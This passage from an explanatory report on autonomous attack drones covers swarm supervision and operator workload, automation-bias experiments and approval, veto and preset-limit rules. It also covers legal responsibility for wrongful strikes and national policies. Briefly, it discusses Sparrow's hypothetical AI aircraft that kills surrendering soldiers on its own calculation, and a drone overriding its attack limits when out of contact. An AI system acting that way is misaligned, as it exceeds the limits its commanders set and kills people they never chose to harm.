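| Can somebody answer for the attack? | The crew and the officer who ordered it | The same people, and the makers for tracking errors | Whoever set the limits, if records show who that was |

The piloted drone comes closest to meeting all five conditions. If its link fails, the drone usually crashes, so the attack tends to end when the pilot loses control.

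With terminal guidance, the pilot can lose the ability to follow the situation and intervene during the last 25 seconds or so of the flight. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 350 metres and a person on foot covers about 35, enough to walk up to the target. The pilot can't rule out that someone will do so, but knows when locking on roughly how long the risk will last.

With the unlinked swarm, people have to make every judgement before launch. If the drones fly for ten minutes and then search for ten, the last attack may be based on information that is 20 minutes old. However long the planners spent preparing, they can't know who has driven into the area since. The Russian drone sent to Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so the people who sent it were in this position.

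Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another. An operator needs both a picture of the target and a stop button, because either is of little use without the other. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, similarly argues that when drone swarms are used in disaster response, a human in the loop is not enough unless people can understand, contest and answer for what the system does.

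### Thirty drones in ten minutes

Suppose 30 drones each need one approval from the same operator within ten minutes. The operator has 20 seconds per decision and no time for anything else, such as answering the radio, looking at the map or asking a scout about a doubtful vehicle.

A simple formula gives the largest number of drones one person can serve:

drones = (T × s) / (k × t)

Here T is the length of the period, s is the share of it the operator can spend on approvals, k is the number of approvals each drone needs in that period, and t is the time a proper check takes. If a check takes 30 seconds and the operator needs half the time for other work, the answer is (600 × 0.5) / (1 × 30), or ten drones.

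Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the requests arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random, each check takes exactly 20 seconds and the operator does nothing else, requests wait an average of about ten seconds with 15 drones and about 90 seconds with 27. With 30, the operator has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, and the queue keeps growing over a long mission.

Waits are likely to be longer with a swarm than with drones arriving at random, since a swarm's drones tend to reach the target area together. If all 30 requests arrive at once, the last drone waits 580 seconds, almost ten minutes. Circling at 20 metres a second, it would fly more than 11 kilometres in that time, and its battery might not last. An operator who knows this has a reason to hurry the first 29 decisions.

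One person can handle more targets by approving them in groups. An officer who sees a column of five tanks can approve all five in little more time than one. This works when the targets are alike and close together. If the five are scattered vehicles that the software has put into one list, and the officer approves the list with a single click in the time of one check, each vehicle may get only a fifth of the scrutiny it would get on its own.

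### One commander and a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the best-known test and answers its title question "Yes!" The researchers studied a swarm of small flying and ground robots built for OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities. The main exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base.

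The commander sat in a building with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. A plan made beforehand divided the mission into phases. The commander started each phase and could add orders, such as to watch the outside of a particular building. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, and the robots found their own way. Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University, and said about driving each vehicle, "a single human can't do that".

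Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 percent showed overload, which amounts to a little over half an hour out of roughly 17 hours. But Adams and colleagues report that workload crossed the overload threshold frequently, so there must have been many short peaks. These could matter a lot in combat if they come when several drones find something at once.

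The study had only two participants. Both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so the result shows what experts can do, not what an ordinary soldier could do after a short course. On the main days of data collection, 81 to 93 of the robots were real and the rest were simulated. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model instead of measuring it, which is a serious gap because the job is largely visual.

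The commander also had people to swap batteries, watch for accidents and look after the network. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five human roles behind a swarm developed in line with OFFSET's aims, including an operator who gave the orders and an engineer who monitored the robots' health. "One person per swarm" may therefore mean that one person gives the orders while several others keep the swarm running.

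More important for weapons, the exercise barely tested judgement about targets. Printed tags that cameras could easily read stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs, so nobody had to judge from a person's behaviour whether they were a civilian or a fighter. The design also assumed a reliable data link, although individual robots sometimes lost contact. Adams and colleagues measured whether a commander could run a mission without too much strain, but not how often a commander would approve a wrong attack.

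An earlier DARPA contest, in which robots explored underground spaces under a single supervisor, suggests that this judgement is hard to remove. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that one team designed its robots to need very little human help, but in the field the supervisor noticed that they sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong location. The supervisor's workload increased substantially as the fleet grew, though a better interface later reduced it.

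The size of a swarm can also change during a mission, as drones crash or new ones arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested this on 34 people recruited online. Each watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours and had to name the colour of the one that vanished. When the number rose by eight from one clip to the next, accuracy was lower than for a group whose size hadn't changed. Participants described relief when the number fell, but after a drop of two they tended to rate the work at least as hard as when they had already been watching the smaller number.

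The task was deliberately simple, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most such monitoring. Their participants faced no danger and chose no targets. Still, an operator adjusting to eight extra drones is probably poorly placed to judge what the new ones have found.

### Do people check the machine's advice?

Twenty seconds help only if the operator uses them to check the machine's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such recommendations without adequate checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected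 its identification.

Horowitz and Kahn had earlier tested both errors on 9,000 adults in nine countries, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants identified a possible military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice, while those with a little knowledge leaned towards trusting it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. A swarm operator who has taken a short course might well belong to the group with a little knowledge.

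Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less of either bias. Military education may explain this, but the groups differed in other ways that could also explain it. The public had taken the test at least two years earlier, before many people had much practice with chatbots, and came from nine countries instead of one. The cadets were also volunteers earning a little course credit. They typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, and none was tired, frightened or facing 29 more requests.

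Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found much stronger deference in two experiments on simulated killing. Participants saw pictures marked as enemy or civilian, then had to classify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot gave them random advice. When it disagreed with them, they changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than chance. The participants were not soldiers, and the pictures were deliberately hard to remember. They also hadn't been told that the robot's advice was random, so deferring was reasonable if they thought it had seen the pictures better than they had.

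An Australian experiment with 81 officer cadets had the opposite result. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and others had each cadet act as a gunner protecting colleagues. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, somebody appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and the cadet had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had a correct AI label, some a wrong one, and some none. The labels made no significant difference. The first 54 cadets saw clear video. The researchers then darkened and blurred it for another 27, again without a significant effect.

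The blurred round was so small that finding "no significant effect" is weak evidence that the labels made no difference. In one of its two series of clips, cadets decided correctly 72 percent of the time with wrong labels, 69 percent with correct labels and 67 percent with none. Wrong labels are unlikely to improve decisions, so those differences are probably due to chance. With an average of only about 54 decisions for each kind of label, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

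The cadets also had good reasons to ignore the labels. They could usually see the object, they had time, and half the labels they saw were wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. A good targeting system would be right far more often, which might make people more likely to accept its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

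These results are fairly consistent, since people seem to rely on their own eyes when the picture is clear and on the machine when it isn't. A swarm operator with 20 seconds and a small, shaky image would be closer to Holbrook's participants than to the Australian cadets. How much closer is unknown, because no one has published an experiment in which trained operators approve real attacks by a swarm.

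### Approve, veto or set limits

An army can require a person to approve every attack, let a person veto attacks that will otherwise go ahead, or set limits on area, time and target category beforehand. Approval and veto look similar on a screen, but when the operator is too busy to answer, an attack that needs approval doesn't happen, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead.

Suppose a swarm proposes 30 attacks, of which three are on wrong targets. The operator has time to check only half of them, catches two in three of the wrong ones he checks, and never rejects a right one. On average, the results are:

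| Rule | Attacks on right targets | Attacks on wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| The operator must approve each attack | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| The operator can veto an attack | 27 | 2 |
| Nobody supervises | 27 | 3 |

The veto lets through twice as many proper attacks but also four times as many wrong ones. In this example, it prevents only one of the three wrong attacks that an unsupervised swarm would make. A commander who judges results by the number of vehicles destroyed will prefer the veto, particularly if nobody records the wrong attacks.

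The veto makes most sense when waiting for approval is dangerous. If a missile is flying towards a ship, for example, the crew could die because a request went unanswered. An attack on a parked truck rarely justifies the same rule. A veto also requires a better radio link than its supporters sometimes admit. In Ukraine's Swarmer system, the operator can transmit only once a minute. If the drones waited 30 seconds for a veto before each attack, the operator could send one in time for only about half of the attacks.

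Approval is safer because a lost link means no attack. This is also a military weakness, because an enemy can protect a target by jamming the link. Approval can also become routine. Longo warns that oversight rules can end up as prompts on a screen, leaving operators formally responsible but with no practical chance to object. An army could test for this by including known wrong targets in exercises and counting how many its operators approve.

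Limits set in advance work without a link, so they are the only remedy of these that still applies under heavy jamming. How much they protect depends on how large an area the drones may search and for how long. Suppose an area is free of civilian vehicles at launch, and one enters every hour on average, at random. The chance that at least one arrives is about 15 percent within ten minutes and 63 percent within an hour. If the area is four times as large and gets four times the traffic, the chance is already 49 percent after ten minutes. A tight limit on area therefore protects civilians much less if the drones may search for several hours.

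The target category also matters, because few civilian objects resemble an air-defence radar, but "vehicle" covers almost everything on a road. Even a narrow category gives no protection if the objects in it are civilian, as propane tanks at a petrol station usually are.

An army can combine these remedies. It could limit every flight by area, time and category of target, and have a person approve each attack within those limits while the radio link works. The hard choice is what the drones should do when the link fails. The army keeps control if they break off, but it loses some targets that they could have attacked by carrying on without a person's approval.

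### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think armies should aim for "meaningful human command" instead of control. Their model is mission command, which many Western armies already practise. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, its limits and how much risk is acceptable, and leaves subordinates to work out how to do it. Hepworth and colleagues would have commanders treat machines in much the same way.

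Opponents of requiring constant human supervision argue that it needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, so control fails when the fighting is hardest. Supervision also slows the machines to human speed, which removes much of the reason for buying them. Opponents add that a general doesn't control each soldier's trigger finger. Armies rely on orders, training and discipline, and they hold commanders to account for what their units do. On this view, demanding constant control holds machines to a stricter standard than an infantry company.

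Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks a route and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour immediately. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

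That is probably the right decision for an ambulance, since waiting could kill the patient, but a similar decision is harder to justify when the vehicle is armed. For example, a drone might be allowed to attack only west of a road. It finds a rocket launcher just east of the road, can't reach its commander, and attacks because its mission is to destroy launchers. If the drone may exceed the limit whenever nobody answers, the limit doesn't reliably control where it attacks. And if the launcher turns out to be a crane, the commander's later approval or disapproval can't undo the harm to the people beside it.

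Critics can therefore object that "command" lowers the standard while keeping the reassuring adjective. The comparison with soldiers is also weak on the most important point, because a lieutenant, unlike a drone, can understand why an order exists, refuse an unlawful one and face a court afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. They also list two-way communication as a basic requirement, which an unlinked swarm can't meet once it has taken off.

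Their proposal is still a more honest description of the unlinked swarm than an official's promise of control over it. People do command such a weapon, in the sense that they give it a purpose and some limits and then wait. An earlier, stricter version of the idea, which Hepworth and colleagues credit to Devitt (2023), confined the machine to well-defined actions that somebody had approved in advance. It borrowed from the instructions that patients write in case they later can't speak for themselves.

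A strict version of "command" would let software choose freely within its limits but never widen them, and would tighten them when contact is lost. That would be much the same as setting area, time and category beforehand. It could meet the condition of knowing roughly what the weapon will do, and a named commander could answer for it, though a court might not agree. Calling this "command" instead of "control" would still leave nobody able to see the target or call the drones back.

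## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people?

A commander who launches drones that nobody can call back must still obey the law of war. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* says that a commander who uses a swarm has the same duties as one who orders an artillery strike. States remain responsible for what their forces do, and courts can still try individuals for war crimes. The article describes a practical difficulty rather than a loophole, which is that the law expects people to make certain judgements about an attack, and with an autonomous weapon it is possible that nobody made them about the people who died.

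Most of these duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States isn't, but it accepts many of the treaty's rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

### What a commander has to know

**Distinction** means attacking only fighters and military objectives. T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* explains that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

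An air-defence radar almost always meets this test. A truck meets it only if an army owns or uses it, which a camera often can't establish. Choosing an area and a target category can therefore be enough for radars, if the software recognises them reliably. For trucks, the commander also has to rely on what is known about the area. A commander who knows that only army vehicles use a closed stretch of road has good reason to believe that any truck there is military, but an instruction to attack trucks on an ordinary road would be reckless. People are even harder to judge, because a wounded or surrendering soldier is protected and may look much like one who is fighting.

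**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander has to estimate both, but if he specifies only an area and a category of target, he may be able to estimate only an average. Suppose a drone may attack any one of ten fuel tanks at an army depot. Nine stand in an empty yard and the tenth is next to a bus stop where 20 people usually wait. If the drone is equally likely to pick any tank, the average number of people nearby is two, which may sound acceptable, but one time in ten the drone will explode beside 20 people, for no greater advantage than hitting one of the other tanks. The planner can exclude the tenth tank only if he knows about the bus stop, and he can't do the same for a vehicle that might be anywhere when the drone finds it.

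**Precautions in attack** require planners to do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. This duty also covers mistakes people make before launching a weapon. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission considered the American strike on the school in Minab a likely war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

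A commander needs a good reason to send a drone that can't be turned away if a fibre-optic drone, which an operator can still control, could reach the same target. This is a stronger objection to using a drone without a radio link than the fact that its attack can't be cancelled, because shells can't be called back either and they are lawful.

Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that these three duties require human judgement, not just fast data processing. The Protocol partly supports this, because it places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It doesn't specify how long before the explosion they must decide, or whether a judgement about trucks in general counts as a judgement about the truck the drone hits. Lawyers who agree that people must decide can therefore still disagree about whether choosing an area and a category of target is enough.

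### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers need to know whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. For an autonomous drone, that depends heavily on the surroundings. In the invented example of software that looks for military vehicles, about one lock in 19 was wrong at the front, but more than nine in ten were wrong in a town. Reviewers might therefore approve the drone for the front and prohibit it in towns. The approval would then be limited to a specific area and category of target, and a crew that ignored those limits would be using the drone for a purpose nobody had approved.

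*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a military system may have to act without communications, faster than a commander can intervene, and alongside the systems of allied forces. A review of a single drone can easily miss problems that arise only when it interacts with an ally's drones.

Updates cause another problem, because a new model can make different mistakes in the same drone. Ukrainian companies retrain their models when the enemy changes its camouflage. The treaty doesn't specify how large a change requires another review. An army could at least test every new version on a fixed set of pictures and stop its release if false alarms increase. This would not work for a weapon that changed its own program in flight.

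States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether Russia reviewed the software it sent to Zaporizhzhia, or for what use.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is moral as well as legal, because there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings while in use. Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that nobody had enough control over the lift.

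Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war. He imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime. The argument runs as follows:

1. An army may use a kind of weapon only if somebody can normally bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
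2. The machine can't bear it, because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer.
3. The programmers and the commander neither controlled nor foresaw the machine's choice.
4. It is unjust to blame people for what they neither controlled nor foresaw.
5. Nobody is therefore justly to blame, and the army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be held responsible for them. The usual solution is to hold the commander responsible anyway. Sparrow thinks this would eventually be unfair to the commander, who would not control the machine's decisions. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

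Few people want to put the drone itself on trial. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the idea that punishing a machine makes no sense, but that debate concerns sophisticated artificial intelligence, and a classifier that matches pictures is far simpler. The claim that nobody foresaw what the weapon did is much easier to dispute.

### What the people involved could foresee

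A commander who can't foresee which vehicle a drone will attack may still know that it will sometimes attack the wrong one. He can be to blame for taking that risk, just as a driver who speeds past a school is to blame even though he has no idea which child might step into the road. Matthias rejects this argument. In his view, a statistic about how well most lifts run is no guarantee against an error, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for one. That is a fair point about explaining a particular error, but it doesn't remove the blame for taking the risk.

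One basis for holding someone responsible can be **recklessness**, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Suppose one launch in 20 hits a civilian object. A crew that launches one drone will probably not hit one, but an officer who approves 100 launches can be more than 99 percent sure that at least one will. The people who know about the harm are therefore mainly those who approve the weapon's use and see the reports, and they may be far from the launch crew. Any long bombing campaign also makes some civilian deaths nearly certain, so a prosecutor would have to show that the risk was unjustified, for example because the officer ignored bad test results.

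Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which most lawyers think excludes recklessness. Governments could close this gap in the law by changing the definition of the crime, whether or not machines can be blamed.

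**Command responsibility** makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if a human subordinate committed one. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system acting at machine speed may cause harm before the commander has any warning, and that the delay between approval and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do.

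That defence is plausible after the first mistake, but it gets weaker with each report of another one. Commanders may learn from reconnaissance video that a drone hit the wrong building, even if the drone sent nothing back. And when an officer personally orders a launch, his liability doesn't have to depend on a subordinate's crime, because the court can judge him on his own order and what he knew when he gave it.

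Another reply, which Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is a "blank check" under which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. Volunteering makes this fairer to that person but gives them no control. Longo describes the risk that the operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the system who absorbs the blame for a whole organisation's failures. A blank check would avoid this only if the signer were senior enough to stop the launches.

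### When the state answers instead

**State responsibility** means that a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, even if no guilty person is found. If they carry out an unlawful attack, the state owes compensation for the damage, whether a pilot or a program selected the target. Sparrow's argument has little bearing on this, because he wants an individual whom the victims' families can blame.

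Compensation is a weak deterrent if a government treats it as a cost of war, and a state at war is unlikely to pay its enemy's citizens. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns that a state could keep all the records needed to establish its responsibility and disclose none of them at home. The article cites legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make states liable for serious harm by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) likewise wants rules that reach beyond individual human intent.

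### What a swarm adds

In a swarm, an attack may result from messages between many drones, with no single drone making the choice. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls this a "many hands" problem. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, expect emergent behaviour to make responsibility harder to attribute.

Suppose three drones each attack a fuel tank at the same depot. Each follows its rule by checking that its own explosion will spare the houses next door, but the three fires join and burn the houses down. The commander still had to consider the combined effect because he launched the drones as one attack, just as an artillery officer must consider a whole barrage and not only each shell. If the developers had told him that the software accounted for the combined damage, much of the blame would pass to them.

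Swarms make it harder to find out what happened, because investigators need the messages between the drones as well as the program on each one. If those records are destroyed with the drones, a court may be unable to determine whether a bad order or a bad rule caused the deaths. Because the army sent out a weapon that destroys the evidence, the law could require commanders to keep copies of the settings and limits they entered before launch.

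*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides opinion between "fatalists", such as Matthias, who think that the responsibility gap can't be closed, and "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can cope. For the weapons now in use, the deflationists have the better case, and Sparrow largely concedes it. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 resembled artillery that may miss its target, and that whoever fires despite known limits takes responsibility. A drone that recognises propane tanks is much closer to that artillery than to his hypothetical aircraft that acts for its own reasons. Matthias's argument depends mainly on machines that keep learning in use, and there is no public evidence that any attack drone does so. The remaining gap is mostly about what can be proved and how courts define guilty knowledge, but it could still leave many deaths unpunished.

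### Was the Zaporizhzhia strike a war crime?

Moffett accepts that nobody was aiming at the three civilians killed in July 2026, but argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. The most obvious charge would be intentionally attacking a civilian object. At the International Criminal Court, that charge doesn't require the drone to have hit its planners' intended target. The court can try Russians for war crimes in Ukraine even though Russia is not a member, and in 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Russian commanders over attacks on the electricity grid.

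| What a prosecutor would have to prove | Public evidence | Best answer for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Russian forces sent the drone to the petrol station | Ukrainian analysis of the wreckage and its stored terrain pictures | No independent expert has confirmed it |
| They meant to hit the station or its tanks | Recognition code, and attacks on many other stations | The code may come from another drone of the same kind |
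| The station was a civilian object | A city official's statement that the stations had no military importance | Army vehicles may have refuelled there |
| Whoever chose it knew this | Nothing direct, though repeated attacks support an inference | The planner trusted an intelligence report |

The prosecutor would not have to prove that the software picked the tank. If a pilot had flown the same drone to the station, all four facts would still matter and the planner's guilt or innocence would be the same. Autonomy matters more for a separate accusation, that the attack was indiscriminate because the drone could not be directed at a specific military objective. A court would then need to know how often the software mistook other objects for propane tanks and what else stood near the station.

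The code might even make the prosecutor's work easier. Investigators usually have to infer what a pilot intended, but an autonomous drone's target category is written in its code. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators could read it in this case. The code may show what somebody trained the drone to attack, but probably not who decided to send it to that station, or why.

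The strongest counterargument is that fuel is a legitimate target. Armies need it, Zaporizhzhia is close to the front, and soldiers may fill their vehicles at ordinary petrol stations. Ukraine attacks fuel supplies too, as PBS's *Ukrainian drones set a Moscow refinery ablaze in a major attack* describes. On this view, a planner had information that the army was using this station, and the software used "propane tank" only to find the right spot. If so, the station was a military objective, and the deaths would be unlawful only if the planner should have expected excessive civilian harm or had failed to take feasible precautions. The number of victims wouldn't determine whether the attack was lawful, because the legal test is what the planner could reasonably expect beforehand.

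This defence needs evidence about the particular station. A refinery may supply a whole army, but a petrol station mostly serves people who live nearby, and tanks are unlikely to run on propane. Rzeczpospolita reports that, according to local services, the Russian drones also targeted fuel dispensers. Russia would also have to explain how its planners checked each of the many other petrol stations it attacked that summer. The number of attacks makes it more likely that they treated petrol stations in general as targets, though they may have checked each one.

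The law requires both sides to judge each object separately before attacking it. According to the Lieber Institute, Ukrainian drones have struck more than twenty warehouses of the Russian retailer Wildberries since mid-July 2026. Military goods in one warehouse would not make the others lawful targets.

Moffett's conclusion is more likely right than wrong on the public evidence, but only if there was no particular military reason for attacking this station. If the attack was unlawful, Russia is responsible for it even if no court ever identifies the planner.

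### Dignity and the number of deaths

Suppose an autonomous drone obeys every rule and kills an enemy soldier whom a pilot could also lawfully have killed. Some people still object that no human considered him before he died. Sparrow argued in a 2007 article that respect for enemies requires somebody to accept responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that otherwise we treat them "like vermin". The dead soldier's relatives are owed an answer about who killed him and why.

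Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, develops this objection but accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is fairly strong in some limited settings. A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the contrast with accepted weapons is illusory. An artillery crew may kill people it never sees, and nobody considers those people individually either. Sparrow can answer that the crew's officer accepts responsibility for firing, but an officer who launches a drone could accept it too. If the objection is instead that somebody must consider each victim individually, it might be right, but it would condemn much of modern war, not just autonomous weapons.

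The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner says in 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* that a pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, and he doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. Some people would owe their lives to such hesitation, so losing it would matter whatever one thinks about dignity.

Pilots can also be cruel. In a report to the UN Human Rights Council (2025), a UN commission found that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones around Kherson, Ukraine, for more than ten months. It concluded that the attacks were war crimes and that the forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity. Roughly 150 civilians had died in a year, according to JURIST's *UN investigators* (2025). Human Rights Watch analysed 83 videos of such attacks, many of which Russian drone operators had posted online themselves. Although these pilots could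 see their victims and could have turned away, it is hard to believe that the victims died with more dignity than a soldier killed by software.

The main argument for autonomous weapons is that they might kill fewer civilians. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that developers claim self-targeting drones can be more precise than a remote pilot under battlefield conditions. Software also doesn't panic or take revenge. If autonomous weapons did save many lives, anyone who opposes them on grounds of dignity would have to explain why the manner of a soldier's death matters more than those lives.

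A lower rate of civilian deaths per attack doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, however. Suppose that piloted drones kill ten civilians in every 1,000 attacks and autonomous drones kill six. An army that switches and still makes 1,000 attacks kills four fewer civilians. If the new drones are so convenient that it makes 2,000 attacks, it kills 12 civilians instead of ten. How well the software avoids civilians also depends on what its owner wants, since engineers can train it to find civilian targets such as propane tanks as easily as military ones.

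An army can also decline to carry out a lawful attack. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with the law and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out, according to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026). Concerns about dignity could influence the policy adviser even if they don't make the weapon illegal.

Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two kinds of drone. The Kherson deaths are a poor baseline, because an army that wants to kill civilians can do so with either kind. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia can't be turned into a rate, because Russia hasn't disclosed how many autonomous drones it has launched. A fair comparison would count civilians killed and injured per attack and per military target destroyed, in similar places, and would include drones that missed or disappeared.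 Only the armies that launch the drones are likely to have most of that information.

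## What have governments agreed?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Apart from the general law of war, the main limits on them are rules that governments set for their own forces and can change without anybody else's consent.

### National rules

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive doesn't define which level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack, so an officer who chooses an area and a target category might satisfy it.

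The directive allows autonomous weapons. Its main requirement is that senior officials approve most of them twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The reviewers, who include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, look for realistic testing and a design that keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

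President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have come out by late November. The 2023 text is probably still in force, though the Pentagon doesn't always announce such changes. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply autonomous systems to all the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

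In mid-2026, British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes one as telling the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the ...", and reports that other NATO countries were having similar debates. The law of war binds Britain whatever its enemies do, but the government can drop the requirement if it is only British policy.

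Ukraine's defence ministry says of its AI-guided drones that, in Hindustan Times' wording, a human makes the decision to use the technology. This assurance may be weaker than it sounds, because someone also makes that decision when launching a drone that then finds its own target. The assurance rules out such a drone only if "use" means each individual strike.

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because existing law already applies, and he thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

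China told the same meeting that it supports developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, through a mandate that everyone can accept, which commits it to very little. In January, its state television had shown one soldier controlling more than 200 drones that could supposedly replan their flight paths under jamming. Hindustan Times notes that nobody has independently verified the claim. Even if it is true, planning a flight path is different from choosing a target.

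### How one state can block a rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. The convention is mostly a framework. Its rules are in five protocols on subjects such as mines and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice a proposal fails if a single state objects.

A new protocol would bind only the states that joined it, but Russia can use its veto to stop other states from writing one in this forum. A government may want that power because a treaty can also affect countries that don't join. Allies may become reluctant to fight beside an army that uses a banned weapon, and a widely accepted rule may eventually become customary law. India, which has not called for a ban, asked governments at the September meeting to avoid "stigmatization" of emerging technologies.

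Japan and South Korea both argued in September that consensus keeps the countries that build these weapons in the negotiations. A modest rule that Russia, China and the United States obeyed might protect more people than a strict one they ignored.

The CCW, which decides by consensus, has made no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). This excludes a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, which doesn't ban any weapon.

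### The text of September 2026

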